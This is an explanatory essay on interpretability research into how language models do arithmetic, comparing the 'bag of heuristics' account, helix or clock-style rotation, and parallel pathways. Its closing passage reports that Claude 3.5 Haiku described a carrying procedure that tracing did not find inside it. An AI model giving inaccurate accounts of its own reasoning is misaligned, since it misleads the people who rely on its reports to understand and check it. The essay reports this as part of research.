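# Whether an ensemble of learned heuristics counts as executing a reasoning algorithm

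## The question and the concepts it depends on

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict the next word or word fragment. Such models also do arithmetic and answer logic puzzles, although nobody programmed them with rules for either. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that traces a network's behaviour to its internal parts, have looked for the procedures behind these abilities. In some cases they report finding a large collection of partial, overlapping rules whose effects add up to the answer, rather than a single procedure. These findings leave open whether such a collection is an algorithm, and whether a system that uses it is reasoning.

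To solve 226 − 68 by column subtraction, a child writes 68 under 226 and starts on the right. Six is less than eight, so the child borrows a ten and takes eight from sixteen, which leaves 8. The tens column now holds 1, which is less than six, so the child borrows again and takes six from eleven, which leaves 5. The hundreds column has 1 left, so the answer is 158. The same steps work for whole numbers of any length, as long as the second is no larger than the first.

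Someone could also reach 158 from four clues: the answer is between 150 and 180, is even, ends in 8, and is between 140 and 160. Each candidate answer gets one point for every clue it fits.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | 140 to 160 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 156 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 159 | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |
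| 168 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |

Only 158 fits all four clues, though no single clue is enough to identify it. Without the first clue, 148 and 158 tie. The method does not prevent such ties, whereas borrowing, done correctly, cannot produce one.

The first clue comes from a real model, while the other three are simplified stand-ins. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a unit inside Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, that becomes active on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180. They call the collection of such units a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that language models do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". "Heuristic", "algorithm" and "memorization" each have more than one meaning, and much of the disagreement over the finding arises because readers use the terms differently.

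### Algorithms, heuristics and lookup tables

Computer science students learn a list of properties of algorithms that goes back to Donald Knuth. As condensed in *Algorithm*, a University of Washington course page, the list requires an algorithm to finish after a finite number of steps, define each step precisely, take an input, give an output, and use steps basic enough for whatever is carrying them out to perform, but it does not require the output to be correct.

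A narrower definition also requires the procedure to be correct. In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) start from a similar broad notion of an algorithm, as a procedure that has a finite description and halts after finitely many steps on any input. They then call a procedure A an algorithm *for* a function f (a mapping from inputs to outputs), or an exact algorithm, if A(i) = f(i) for every input i in the domain of f. Column subtraction is an exact algorithm for subtraction.

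On their definition, a heuristic for f is a procedure H that gives the wrong output on at least one input but still has some looser relation to f, such as matching it on most inputs or differing from it only slightly. H is also an exact algorithm for the function it does compute, f_H. Whether a procedure counts as a heuristic or an exact algorithm therefore depends on which function it is compared with.

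The remaining possibility is memorised lookup, in which a system retrieves stored answers without computing them. For subtraction with whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 and no negative results, the lookup table would need 501,501 entries. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by searching a database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models are not literally such machines, since they produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

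A complete table also satisfies the narrow definition of an algorithm, because over a finite domain it gives the right output every time. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a construction by the computer scientist Uwe Schöning that uses a table to make a heuristic exact. If the heuristic fails on only finitely many inputs, one can put those inputs and their correct outputs in a table, check the table first, and run the heuristic on everything else. So people who contrast algorithms with memorisation must mean more than correctness over a domain. They also want generality, meaning one finite procedure that fixes the answer for every input in its domain without listing the cases. How much shorter than the list the procedure has to be is a matter of degree, and no standard definition sets a threshold.

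### Three uses of "heuristic"

In computer science, a heuristic is a whole procedure that lacks a guarantee. Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, uses the phrase "heuristic algorithms" without treating it as a contradiction. His examples include compilers, which must analyse programs although no procedure can decide in general whether a program will ever stop, and integer programming, where most computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves every case. Valiant considers using a heuristic principled when people can define exactly what they want but have some reason to believe they cannot get it in every case. Subtraction meets only the first condition, because a fast exact method has existed for centuries. The difficulty of the problem therefore does not explain why a model would subtract by heuristics.

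Psychologists use "heuristic" to mean a mental shortcut for making judgments that saves effort but is less accurate. A shopper who estimates 226 − 68 as 230 − 70, or 160, is using one. Here too, a whole person carries out the heuristic from start to finish, and it yields an answer, even if only a rough one.

Interpretability researchers apply the word "heuristic" to a part of a system. A unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 is a heuristic in their sense, but it doesn't produce an answer, because it favours all thirty-one numbers in that range equally or nearly so. "Heuristic neuron" is a safer name for such a unit because it distinguishes the part from the procedure. Only the whole bag, the unordered set of heuristic neurons whose contributions add up to an output, could be a heuristic in the computer scientist's sense.

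By the broad definition, a trained network that processes a short prompt is running an algorithm of some kind, whatever its neurons respond to, because it performs a fixed, finite number of precisely defined operations and then stops. The slogan "heuristics, not algorithms" therefore can't be taken quite literally. Nikankin and colleagues make a narrower claim. They deny that the model uses a "robust" algorithm, or a single cohesive one, and their standard of comparison is the vertical addition that children learn. Their claim could be about correctness (the model's procedure is not exact for arithmetic) or about organisation (the procedure has no unified plan, only many independent rules). These readings differ because a bag of rules could happen to be right on every input in its domain, and a unified procedure could contain a mistake that makes it wrong on some.

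### What happens inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which operate on tokens. Tokens are words, pieces of words or, in some models, whole numbers. Llama3-8B has a separate token for each number from 0 to 1,000, so it receives the prompt "226 − 68 =" as four tokens. Column subtraction needs the digits 2, 2 and 6 one at a time, but the model receives 226 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model with one token per digit might work differently.

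The network converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that gradually revise them. Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information between positions in the text by computing, for each token, a weighted mix of the information at other positions. On arithmetic prompts, a small number of heads copy information about the two numbers and the operator to the last position, which holds the equals sign.

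The MLP then processes each position separately. In Llama3-8B every MLP has about fourteen thousand neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the incoming vector, its activation, and has a fixed output vector of its own. If the activations are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and the output vectors are v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, the MLP's output is the sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

which the network adds to the vector already at that position. The order of the terms makes no difference to a sum, and this is the sense in which a bag of heuristic neurons within a layer is unordered. Across layers there is an order, since later neurons receive what earlier ones wrote.

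After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the model's most probable answer. For the model to answer 158, the logit of "158" must exceed those of "148", "159" and every other token. A heuristic neuron contributes when its output vector raises the logits of a group of numbers at once, much as a clue in the table gave points to several candidates.

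### Patching and ablation

Since training sets the network's weights, researchers have no design document that explains how it works. They can record activations and look for patterns, but a pattern shows only that some information is present. Millière and Buckner stress that a model may carry information that plays no role in its output. To find out which information the model uses, researchers change its internal states and observe how the output changes.

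In activation patching, researchers replace a value inside the model with the corresponding value from another input. Nikankin and colleagues pair "226 − 68 =" with a prompt such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They run the second prompt and store the activations. Then they run the first prompt, overwrite the output of one attention head or MLP with its stored value, and let the rest of the computation proceed. If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the overwritten part was carrying something the answer depends on, whereas if nothing changes, it probably was not.

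Their measure combines the two shifts. Write r for the original answer and r′ for the answer to the other prompt, P for probabilities before the intervention and P* for those after it. The effect is

E = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

In an invented example, patching one MLP raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The first fraction is then 2, the second is 1, and E is 1.5. Nikankin and colleagues average E over many prompts for each component. Components with large effects are candidates for the circuit, the subset of the model that performs the task.

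Ablation removes a component's contribution without adding one that favors a different answer. Researchers set a neuron's activation to zero, or fix it at its average over many prompts, and see what gets worse. Zeroing is cruder, because a component may never output zero in normal operation. Using the average keeps what is common to all the prompts and removes what is specific to this one. If the neuron for results between 150 and 180 does what its activity suggests, switching it off should lower the score of 158 on "226 − 68 =" and make little difference to "900 − 100 =". If switching it off damaged both equally, that would suggest the neuron does something broader than its label.

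### Marr's levels and three separate questions

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system needs explanation at three levels. The computational level specifies what the system computes, as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Subtraction, for example, maps the pair (226, 68) to 158. The algorithmic level specifies the procedure that produces the mapping, such as column subtraction. The implementational level specifies the physical form in which the procedure runs, which for column subtraction could be pencil marks, gears or silicon. A description of a heuristic neuron involves two of these levels. The rule "favour 150 to 180" describes part of the procedure, while the fact that a particular neuron in Llama3-8B carries it out is closer to implementation.

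Marr's scheme shows why it is risky to say that a model computes subtraction *by* heuristics. Van Rooij and colleagues criticize psychologists who describe a mental capacity by a function f that is too hard to compute exactly and then explain that capacity by a heuristic, which computes a different function, f_H. On any input where f and f_H differ, the computational description predicts one response and the algorithmic description another, so evidence for either counts against the other. The consistent option is to say that the system computes f_H, though they admit that this may replace the capacity the psychologist set out to explain with a different one.

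A wrong answer does not by itself show that a system is computing a different function. When a child forgets to borrow and gets a subtraction wrong, a teacher does not conclude that the child was computing something other than subtraction. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which distraction or fatigue can impair. A model's errors might likewise come from its procedure or from something that interferes with it. A list of right and wrong answers rarely settles which, so deciding usually requires evidence about the algorithmic level.

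What the model computes is therefore a separate question from whether the procedure behind it is an algorithm. Matching outputs alone cannot settle the second question, because column subtraction and a complete lookup table give the same answer for every input the table covers. A system executes a given algorithm only if its internal states also play the roles of that algorithm's steps. Marr's levels don't settle whether running the procedure is reasoning, which depends on what reasoning is. On the classical view, which many associate with Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 work on the structure of thought, to reason is to apply general rules to structured symbols because of their form, regardless of what the symbols are about. On a graded account, a system reasons to a greater or lesser degree depending on how general and reliable its procedures are, and those procedures may consist of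 heuristics.

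## How heuristic neurons produce an answer to an arithmetic problem

Nikankin and colleagues examined four language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They did not train the models further on arithmetic, because they wanted to see what mechanism general training on text produces. Most of the detail they give concerns Llama3-8B.

Each prompt holds a single problem, such as "226 − 68 =", with no solved examples before it. The two numbers (the operands) lie between 0 and 300, and the answer must be a single token. That condition excludes negative results, and also anything above 1,000 in the Llama models or above 520 in the other two. Division means whole-number division, so the right answer to 45 ÷ 4 is 11. The models differ enormously on these problems, as their percentages of correct answers show:

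| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama3-70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

About half of the division problems have the answer 0, which inflates the two older models' division scores. Both models get more than nine in ten subtraction problems wrong.

### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

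For each of the four operations, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 problems that the model answers correctly and ran activation patching on every attention head and MLP at each of the four token positions. Very few heads mattered. In Llama3-8B, a head in layer 16 copies the first number to the last position, a head in layer 15 copies the second number, and a head in layer 2 copies the operator. Including these three, addition, subtraction and division each need six heads, and multiplication needs twenty.

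The MLPs had larger effects than the attention heads. The first MLP works on each number separately, and its neurons add numerical features to the token. One neuron is active for numbers above 100, another for numbers that end in 8, and a third for numbers near 17 or near 170. From layer 16 onwards, the MLPs matter at the last position, where the answer has to appear. This agrees with the results from simple classifiers trained to predict the answer from the vector at a given layer and position, which succeed only at the last position from layer 16 onwards.

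The heads and MLPs with large effects make up the circuit. To check that it does the work, the researchers fixed every other component at its average over all arithmetic prompts and measured how well the right answer still scored. Their measure, NL, is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so it equals 1 when the right answer wins. Write NL(M) for the whole model, NL(∅) for the model with every component fixed at its average, and NL(c) for the model with only the circuit running. The circuit's faithfulness is then

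F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

Suppose averaging everything lowers NL to 0.5, and the circuit alone reaches 0.98. NL(M) is 1 because the test uses only problems the model gets right. Faithfulness is then (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96.

For Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues report an average faithfulness of 0.96, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. They take this to mean that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. But NL is only a proxy for accuracy. In the invented example, an NL of 0.98 means that another token ranks above the right answer, so the circuit gets the problem wrong and still scores 0.96. An average of 0.96 could come from a circuit that gets nearly every problem right and misses a few by a wide margin, or from one that misses many by a narrow margin.

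Patching the MLP neurons one at a time showed that a small minority have large effects. Faithfulness stayed high when Nikankin and colleagues kept only the 200 strongest neurons in each of the sixteen layers from layer 16 on, about 1.5% of the neurons there, and fixed the others in those layers at their averages. The sets for different operations overlap only partly. On average, two operations share 54% of the neurons in their combined sets, so the researchers treat the four operations as four circuits, with 3,200 top neurons each.

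Removing a set of neurons tests whether the model can do without it, whereas keeping only that set tests whether it is enough. *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the removal test on Llama3-8B with a smaller set, the 320 neurons with the strongest effect on addition. Zeroing these neurons cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 randomly chosen neurons left it at 92.1%.

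### A neuron as a key and a value

To explain why so few neurons could be enough, Nikankin and colleagues use an interpretation of MLPs that Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021. It treats a neuron's incoming weights as its key and its output vector as its value. The more closely the MLP's input vector matches the key, the more strongly the neuron activates. In ordinary text, Geva's group found keys that match a topic or a sequence of words, and values that favor plausible continuations. Nikankin and colleagues expected keys in arithmetic to match numerical patterns, and values to favor numbers that fit those patterns.

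They tested each neuron's key and value separately. For the key, they plotted the neuron's activation for every pair of operands and looked for patterns. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 produces a diagonal band on the subtraction plot, because all pairs with the same difference lie on one diagonal. For the value, they passed the neuron's output vector alone through the model's final step, a technique known as the logit lens, to see which number tokens' scores it raises most.

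Many neurons activate on a pattern involving both operands, and their value vectors promote the answers that fit it. Nikankin and colleagues call these neurons direct heuristics. One neuron in layer 29 is active on subtractions whose result is divisible by 8, and the ten numbers it promotes most include 192, 384, 288 and 96, all multiples of 8. A multiplication neuron in layer 30 responds to multiples of 13, and the ten numbers it promotes most are all multiples of 13, including 585, 936, 546 and 637.

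Other neurons respond to only one of the operands. One neuron in layer 16 is active in additions where an operand is below about 100, but the numbers it raises most are 922, 169, 322 and 258, which have no evident connection with small operands. The researchers call these indirect heuristics and suggest that their values often carry features for later neurons to use. They infer this from the mismatch between the operands that activate a neuron and the numbers it raises, and did not trace an indirect neuron's output to the later neurons that use it.

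By inspecting many activation plots, the researchers arrived at five types of heuristic:

| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | result of an addition between 240 and 270 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a given remainder | result of a subtraction divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | the digits of an operand or the result fit a template | result with 5 in the tens place |
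| Identical operands | the two operands are equal | in subtraction, raises 0 |
| Multi-result (division only) | the result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | result 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

A program then assigned the labels. For each neuron and heuristic, it listed all k problems that meet the heuristic's condition. It also listed the k problems on which the neuron is most active or, for a direct heuristic, adds most to the logit of the right answer. The score is the share of the k problems that appear on both lists. If the score was at least 0.6, the neuron got the label, and one neuron could have several. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation implement at least one heuristic. The researchers found no clear pattern in the rest.

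The 0.6 threshold is stricter for some heuristics than for others. With operands from 0 to 300, there are 45,451 subtraction problems without a negative result, and 4,216 of them have a result between 150 and 180. To be labeled with that range, a neuron needs at least 2,530 of these among the 4,216 problems that activate it most. A neuron with no connection to the range would score about 0.09, so the label is informative. But the first operand is even in about half of all problems, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would already score about 0.5 for that condition, and a slight tendency to activate more when the first operand is even would raise its score above 0.6. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of what each neuron does, and they set the threshold by estimating false matches and missed matches by hand.

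The result also depends on which labels are available. Du and colleagues applied the same matching method to their 320 addition neurons with a narrower list of labels, covering only the ones, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. Only 66 neurons, about 20%, matched a label. They concluded that the problems on which a neuron is most active only partly reveal its function.

### How partial rules settle on 158

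In this illustration, three direct heuristics apply to "226 − 68 =". The first matches answers between 150 and 180, the second matches answers ending in 8, and the third matches answers between 140 and 165. Only the first comes from a real neuron. The first two together match 158, 168 and 178, and the third narrows these to 158.

The model doesn't rule out any number, though. Suppose that one heuristic adds 2 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 1.5 to every number ending in 8, a third adds 1 to every number from 140 to 165, and nothing else contributes. Then the right answer, 158, has the highest logit, at 4.5. 168 and 178 have 3.5 each, and 155, which lies in both ranges but ends in the wrong digit, has 3. But if the candidates are all the numbers from 0 to 1,000, the formula that turns logits into probabilities gives 158 slightly less than 5%, because each of the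 other thousand numbers also gets some probability.

If three neurons implement each rule instead of one, every contribution triples, the score for 158 exceeds the next highest by 3 instead of 1, and its probability rises to about 78%. This is why many weak, repetitive rules can produce a confident answer. Losing a single neuron should therefore do little harm, but losing every neuron behind one rule could do a lot. Without the rule for the last digit, for example, all sixteen numbers from 150 to 165 would tie.

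### Switching the heuristics off

Nikankin and colleagues tested the mechanism with two knockout experiments, in one of which they removed a whole heuristic at a time. For each heuristic, they took 100 problems that meet its condition and 100 that do not, all correctly answered, then set every neuron labeled with that heuristic to zero and measured accuracy again. On the problems that meet the condition, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%. For most heuristics, it fell less on the other problems.

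After a drop of 29 points, the model is still right about two times in three. The researchers offer two reasons why accuracy doesn't fall further. Some neurons miss problems they should respond to, and every problem meets the conditions of several heuristics, so the others still support the answer when one is removed. We would expect the second reason, because the model adds up many contributions to produce an answer.

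The other experiment started from individual problems. For each one, the researchers listed all the heuristics that its operands and correct result satisfy. For "226 − 68 =", the list would include "first operand even" and "result between 150 and 180". They then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics, up to a set number. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply to the problem. Removing the matching neurons reduced accuracy far more than the control did in all four models, and the effect was stronger in the Llama models than in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

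Removing enough neurons of any kind will eventually break a model, so the control removes the same number of neurons with labels that don't fit the problem. The labels, however rough, therefore predict which neurons a given answer depends on.

Du and colleagues tried to push the model to a particular wrong answer, which is harder than making its answers worse with a knockout. They trained a small classifier to predict each digit of the result from the activations of their 320 neurons, and used its weights to rank the neurons by their importance for each digit. To change the last digit from 6 to 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and moved the top 50 neurons for 7 to their average activation on problems whose answers end in 7. In their example, the model then answers 137 to "120 + 16 =". Across all pairs of digits, this worked for 81% of problems in the ones place and 68% in the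 tens place, but only 39% in the hundreds place, even with 100 neurons. For the last two digits, at least, this is better evidence that particular neurons support particular answers than any loss of accuracy from a knockout.

### Why some problems go wrong

Llama3-8B gets some arithmetic problems wrong, and a bag of heuristics could cause these errors in two ways. Too few heuristics might apply to the problem, or the right heuristics might exist but be poorly implemented. For example, a neuron that responds to most problems with an even first operand might not respond to this one, or its value vector might raise the right answer's logit only slightly.

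Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems satisfied more heuristics on average, which is evidence against the idea that the model fails because too few heuristics apply. The heuristic neurons' total contribution to the logit of the right answer was slightly higher for the problems the model got right. The researchers conclude that the model fails mainly because these neurons support the right answer too weakly.

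The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The samples are small, and Nikankin and colleagues describe the advantage as slight. They also measured support only for the right answer, but a model answers wrongly when another number gets more support. A problem that satisfies many heuristics may also give partial support to many wrong numbers, which would fit the finding that the problems the model gets wrong satisfy more heuristics. Checking this would require comparing the total support for the right answer with the total for the number the model gave.

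### The heuristics during training

A model could begin with one mechanism and replace it with another during training. Researchers can check this in Pythia-6.9B because its developers published copies of the model saved during training. Nikankin and colleagues examined the final copy, saved after 143,000 training steps, and earlier copies at intervals of 10,000 steps back to step 23,000, which they report is the earliest copy that performs well at arithmetic.

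Nikankin and colleagues found that the final heuristic neurons gained their labels gradually during training. Each copy of the model from earlier in training also had heuristic neurons that later lost their labels, but these mattered less, because the neurons shared with the final model accounted on average for 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution at that stage. In every copy, removing 25 well-matched heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero on problems the model had answered correctly, while removing 25 randomly chosen heuristic neurons per layer reduced it much less. On their project page, they write that this makes "the existence of another algorithm-based mechanism unlikely".

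This evidence is limited in two ways. The record starts about 16% of the way through training, so it can't show what came before. The final Pythia-6.9B also gets only 4% of subtractions and 30% of additions right, so the gradual growth of its heuristics is weak evidence about how Llama3-8B came to get 96% of its subtractions right. A model that had found a better procedure during training would presumably have done better at the end.

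### Neither an algorithm nor memorisation?

There is fairly good evidence that the model has not memorised individual answers. A range neuron responds to thousands of problems, and its value raises the scores of dozens of numbers at once, which we would not expect from a table of stored answers. Nikankin and colleagues still call the neurons memorised heuristics, and they place the whole mechanism between an algorithm and memorisation. On this view, training has stored rules that each cover many problems. The claim rests on what the neurons respond to, since the researchers did not compare problems that occurred in the training text with problems that did not.

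The case against a robust algorithm is harder to make, because it requires showing that something is absent. Imperfect accuracy is some evidence for it, but not conclusive evidence. Column subtraction without slips would score 100%, but a faulty or disturbed version of a single procedure would also make mistakes. The knockouts don't settle the question either, because removing the tens column from column subtraction would also make the answers worse, in a way that depends on the problem. The remaining evidence is that the researchers looked at the neurons and saw many separate patterns rather than a single plan. How much this counts for depends on whether their method could have found a plan, and they raise two doubts about that themselves.

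The matching program scores one neuron at a time against a list of heuristic types, which are patterns that people found recognisable. It could therefore miss a step of a procedure that several hundred neurons carry out together, because each neuron might still match a label such as "result between 150 and 180". For example, other researchers describe addition in language models as rotation along a helix. A label for a single neuron would not express this rotation, because it is a property of a whole set of activations.

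The other doubt is that Llama3-8B's tokens represent whole numbers rather than separate digits, but the model may still work on digits. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, searched Llama3-8B for neurons whose activations depend on the digits in one place, such as the 7 and the 1 in 347 + 231. They sorted these neurons into groups for the ones, tens and hundreds. When they replaced the ones group's activations in 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 261 + 512 = 773, the model's answer became 573, with only the last digit changed. In their addition tests, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer for 51% of problems in the ones place, 33% in the tens and 68.5% in the hundreds.

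Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristic neurons are fragments of these groups. A result that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5 ends in 4 or 9, so a neuron that detects such results depends on the ones digit. A result between 900 and 999 has 9 in the hundreds place. Among the strongest neurons in each group, the heuristics tended to match the group's digit. The ones group included a neuron for even results, and the hundreds group included one for results from 900 to 999. They describe this part of their work as small and exploratory.

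If Baeumel and colleagues are right, the individual neurons are much as Nikankin and colleagues describe them, but "bag" understates how organized they are. The process would still be far from column addition. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belong to one of the groups, so swapping a group's activations is a blunt intervention. The main experiments also left out every problem that requires carrying. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues gave the ones group activations from a problem with a carry, and the tens digit of the answer mostly did not change. They conclude that other parts of the model probably handle carrying, but they did not identify those parts. Carrying connects the columns in the method that children learn, and without it there are three separate sums. The results differ for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that has one token per digit and so writes the answer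 one digit at a time. Before the model writes the first digit, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group for the hundreds, a smaller and short-lived one for the tens, and none for the ones.

Nikankin and colleagues searched for the circuit using only problems that the model answers correctly, to exclude components unrelated to correct arithmetic. The practice is common, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), which looks for the same neurons in word problems and code, lists it as a limitation. The faithfulness of 0.96 therefore applies only to problems the model gets right. A model might handle some problems by a different route that usually fails, and a circuit found this way would not include it. Llama3-8B answers nearly all addition and subtraction problems correctly, so few are excluded, but it gets 16% of multiplication problems wrong.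 Pythia-6.9B answers only about one subtraction problem in twenty-five correctly, so its subtraction circuit describes what happens on only that small share.

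## Other descriptions of the same arithmetic: rotations and parallel pathways

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first worked out how a model stores a number in the vector at that number's token, rather than starting from single neurons. They then looked for the parts of the network that change this vector. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums a + b with a and b from 0 to 99, and concluded that all three models add by rotation, like moving the hand of a clock.

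GPT-J gets 80.5% of these sums right and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, far more than Nikankin and colleagues recorded. Kantamneni and Tegmark used smaller numbers and put an instruction before each sum, and they say the instruction improved the results significantly. The two groups therefore studied some of the same models at quite different levels of accuracy.

### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on every whole number from 0 to 360 and recorded the vectors after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into repeating waves, showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers up to 99, the vectors also contained a part that grows roughly in a straight line. They combined these patterns, plus a wave of period 100, in one formula:

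helix(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine numbers, and C is a matrix, fitted to the data, that maps them into the model's much longer vector. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle. On the circle of period 10, the position depends only on the last digit of a, and on the circle of period 2, only on whether a is odd or even. A circle combined with a straight line traces a helix, hence the name.

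The researchers chose the periods partly by judgement. The wave of period 2 disappears from the analysis if the number 361 is included, and they picked 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The case for the helix therefore rests on patching. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced the vector at that number with helix(a), and measured how much the logit of the right answer to a + b rose. At the best layer, the model's own vector for a raised the logit by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21. A nine-number summary from principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything.

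The helix does less well on some other tasks. When GPT-J multiplies a by 1.5, the helix raises the right answer's logit by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real vector and 6.65 for the nine-number summary. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the vectors may hold further structure that GPT-J uses for these tasks. GPT-J also seems to store three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, so their account covers a narrower range of numbers than the heuristics study, which used operands of up to 300.

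### Adding 36 and 59 by rotation

On a circle of period T, adding 1 to a number is a turn of 360°/T. Adding two numbers means adding their angles and dropping any full turns.

| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | about 95 |

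If the angles could be read exactly, the circle of period 100 would be enough, since 342° divided by 3.6° is 95. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle, so an error of more than 1.8° would give 94 or 96. On the circle of period 10, neighbours are 36° apart, so it fixes the last digit as 5 despite small errors. A rough reading of the period-100 circle is then enough, because any angle between 324° and 360° means a number between 90 and 100, and only 95 ends in 5.

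This procedure has no carrying step. When the small circle passes a full turn it loses a ten, but the large circle's angle already includes that ten. The circles alone cannot distinguish 95 from 195, because all four periods divide 100. The straight-line part of the helix could distinguish them.

To see which mistakes to expect, suppose each circle adds to a candidate's score the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the sum. The correct sum, 95, then scores 4, while 85 and 105 score about 3.8. The numbers 94 and 96 score only about 1.1, because they have the wrong parity and the wrong last digit. When a model that adds this way makes a mistake, it should usually be off by ten.

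Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers to addition problems, 45.7% are ten too low and 27.9% are ten too high. Failed carrying would produce answers that are ten too low, so Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether those mistakes are more common when the last digits add up to ten or more. They found no significant difference and trace the errors to the last stage, where the model turns the rotated helix into scores for the answer tokens.

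Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest why a model would use circles. They fitted a straight line almost perfectly to GPT-J's number vectors, then added numbers by adding positions along it. For answers below 100, this was correct less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was correct more than 80% of the time. Small errors in position lead to wrong answers on a line but are mostly harmless on a circle with ten well-separated points.

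### Where GPT-J does the adding

Kantamneni and Tegmark call the procedure the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits.

The best evidence for the middle stage comes from patching at the last position. At some layers, nine numbers describing the helix of a + b restore the right answer better than 27 principal components do. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) are enough to answer 80% of the problems when the rest are held at their averages. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted each of these neurons' inputs with a formula made of linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted values preserved about 75%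 of the performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark showed GPT-J's state before and after the addition, but they did not find the step that creates the sum. Rotating by an angle normally requires multiplication, as in cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but a neuron in GPT-J adds up its inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve. One such neuron cannot single out a particular sum. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both push its total over some threshold, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must do so as well, because those two problems have the same combined total. Several neurons must work together, and the researchers say they could not isolate how. They suspect a trigonometric identity like the one above, though small networks can reach the same result by a different method, known as "Pizza".

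### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a study of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers broke down the model's activity into features, which are patterns that people can interpret, and traced which features influence which others. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out its last digit exactly.

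The rough path gives a value near 92. The other path contains features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promote answers ending in 5. To check that the paths are separate, the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, while the same logic predicts 92, so the paths do not behave quite as neatly as the first result suggests.

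When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found no such procedure inside it, so the model's account is poor evidence of how it does arithmetic. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but learned to do arithmetic separately, without such explanations.

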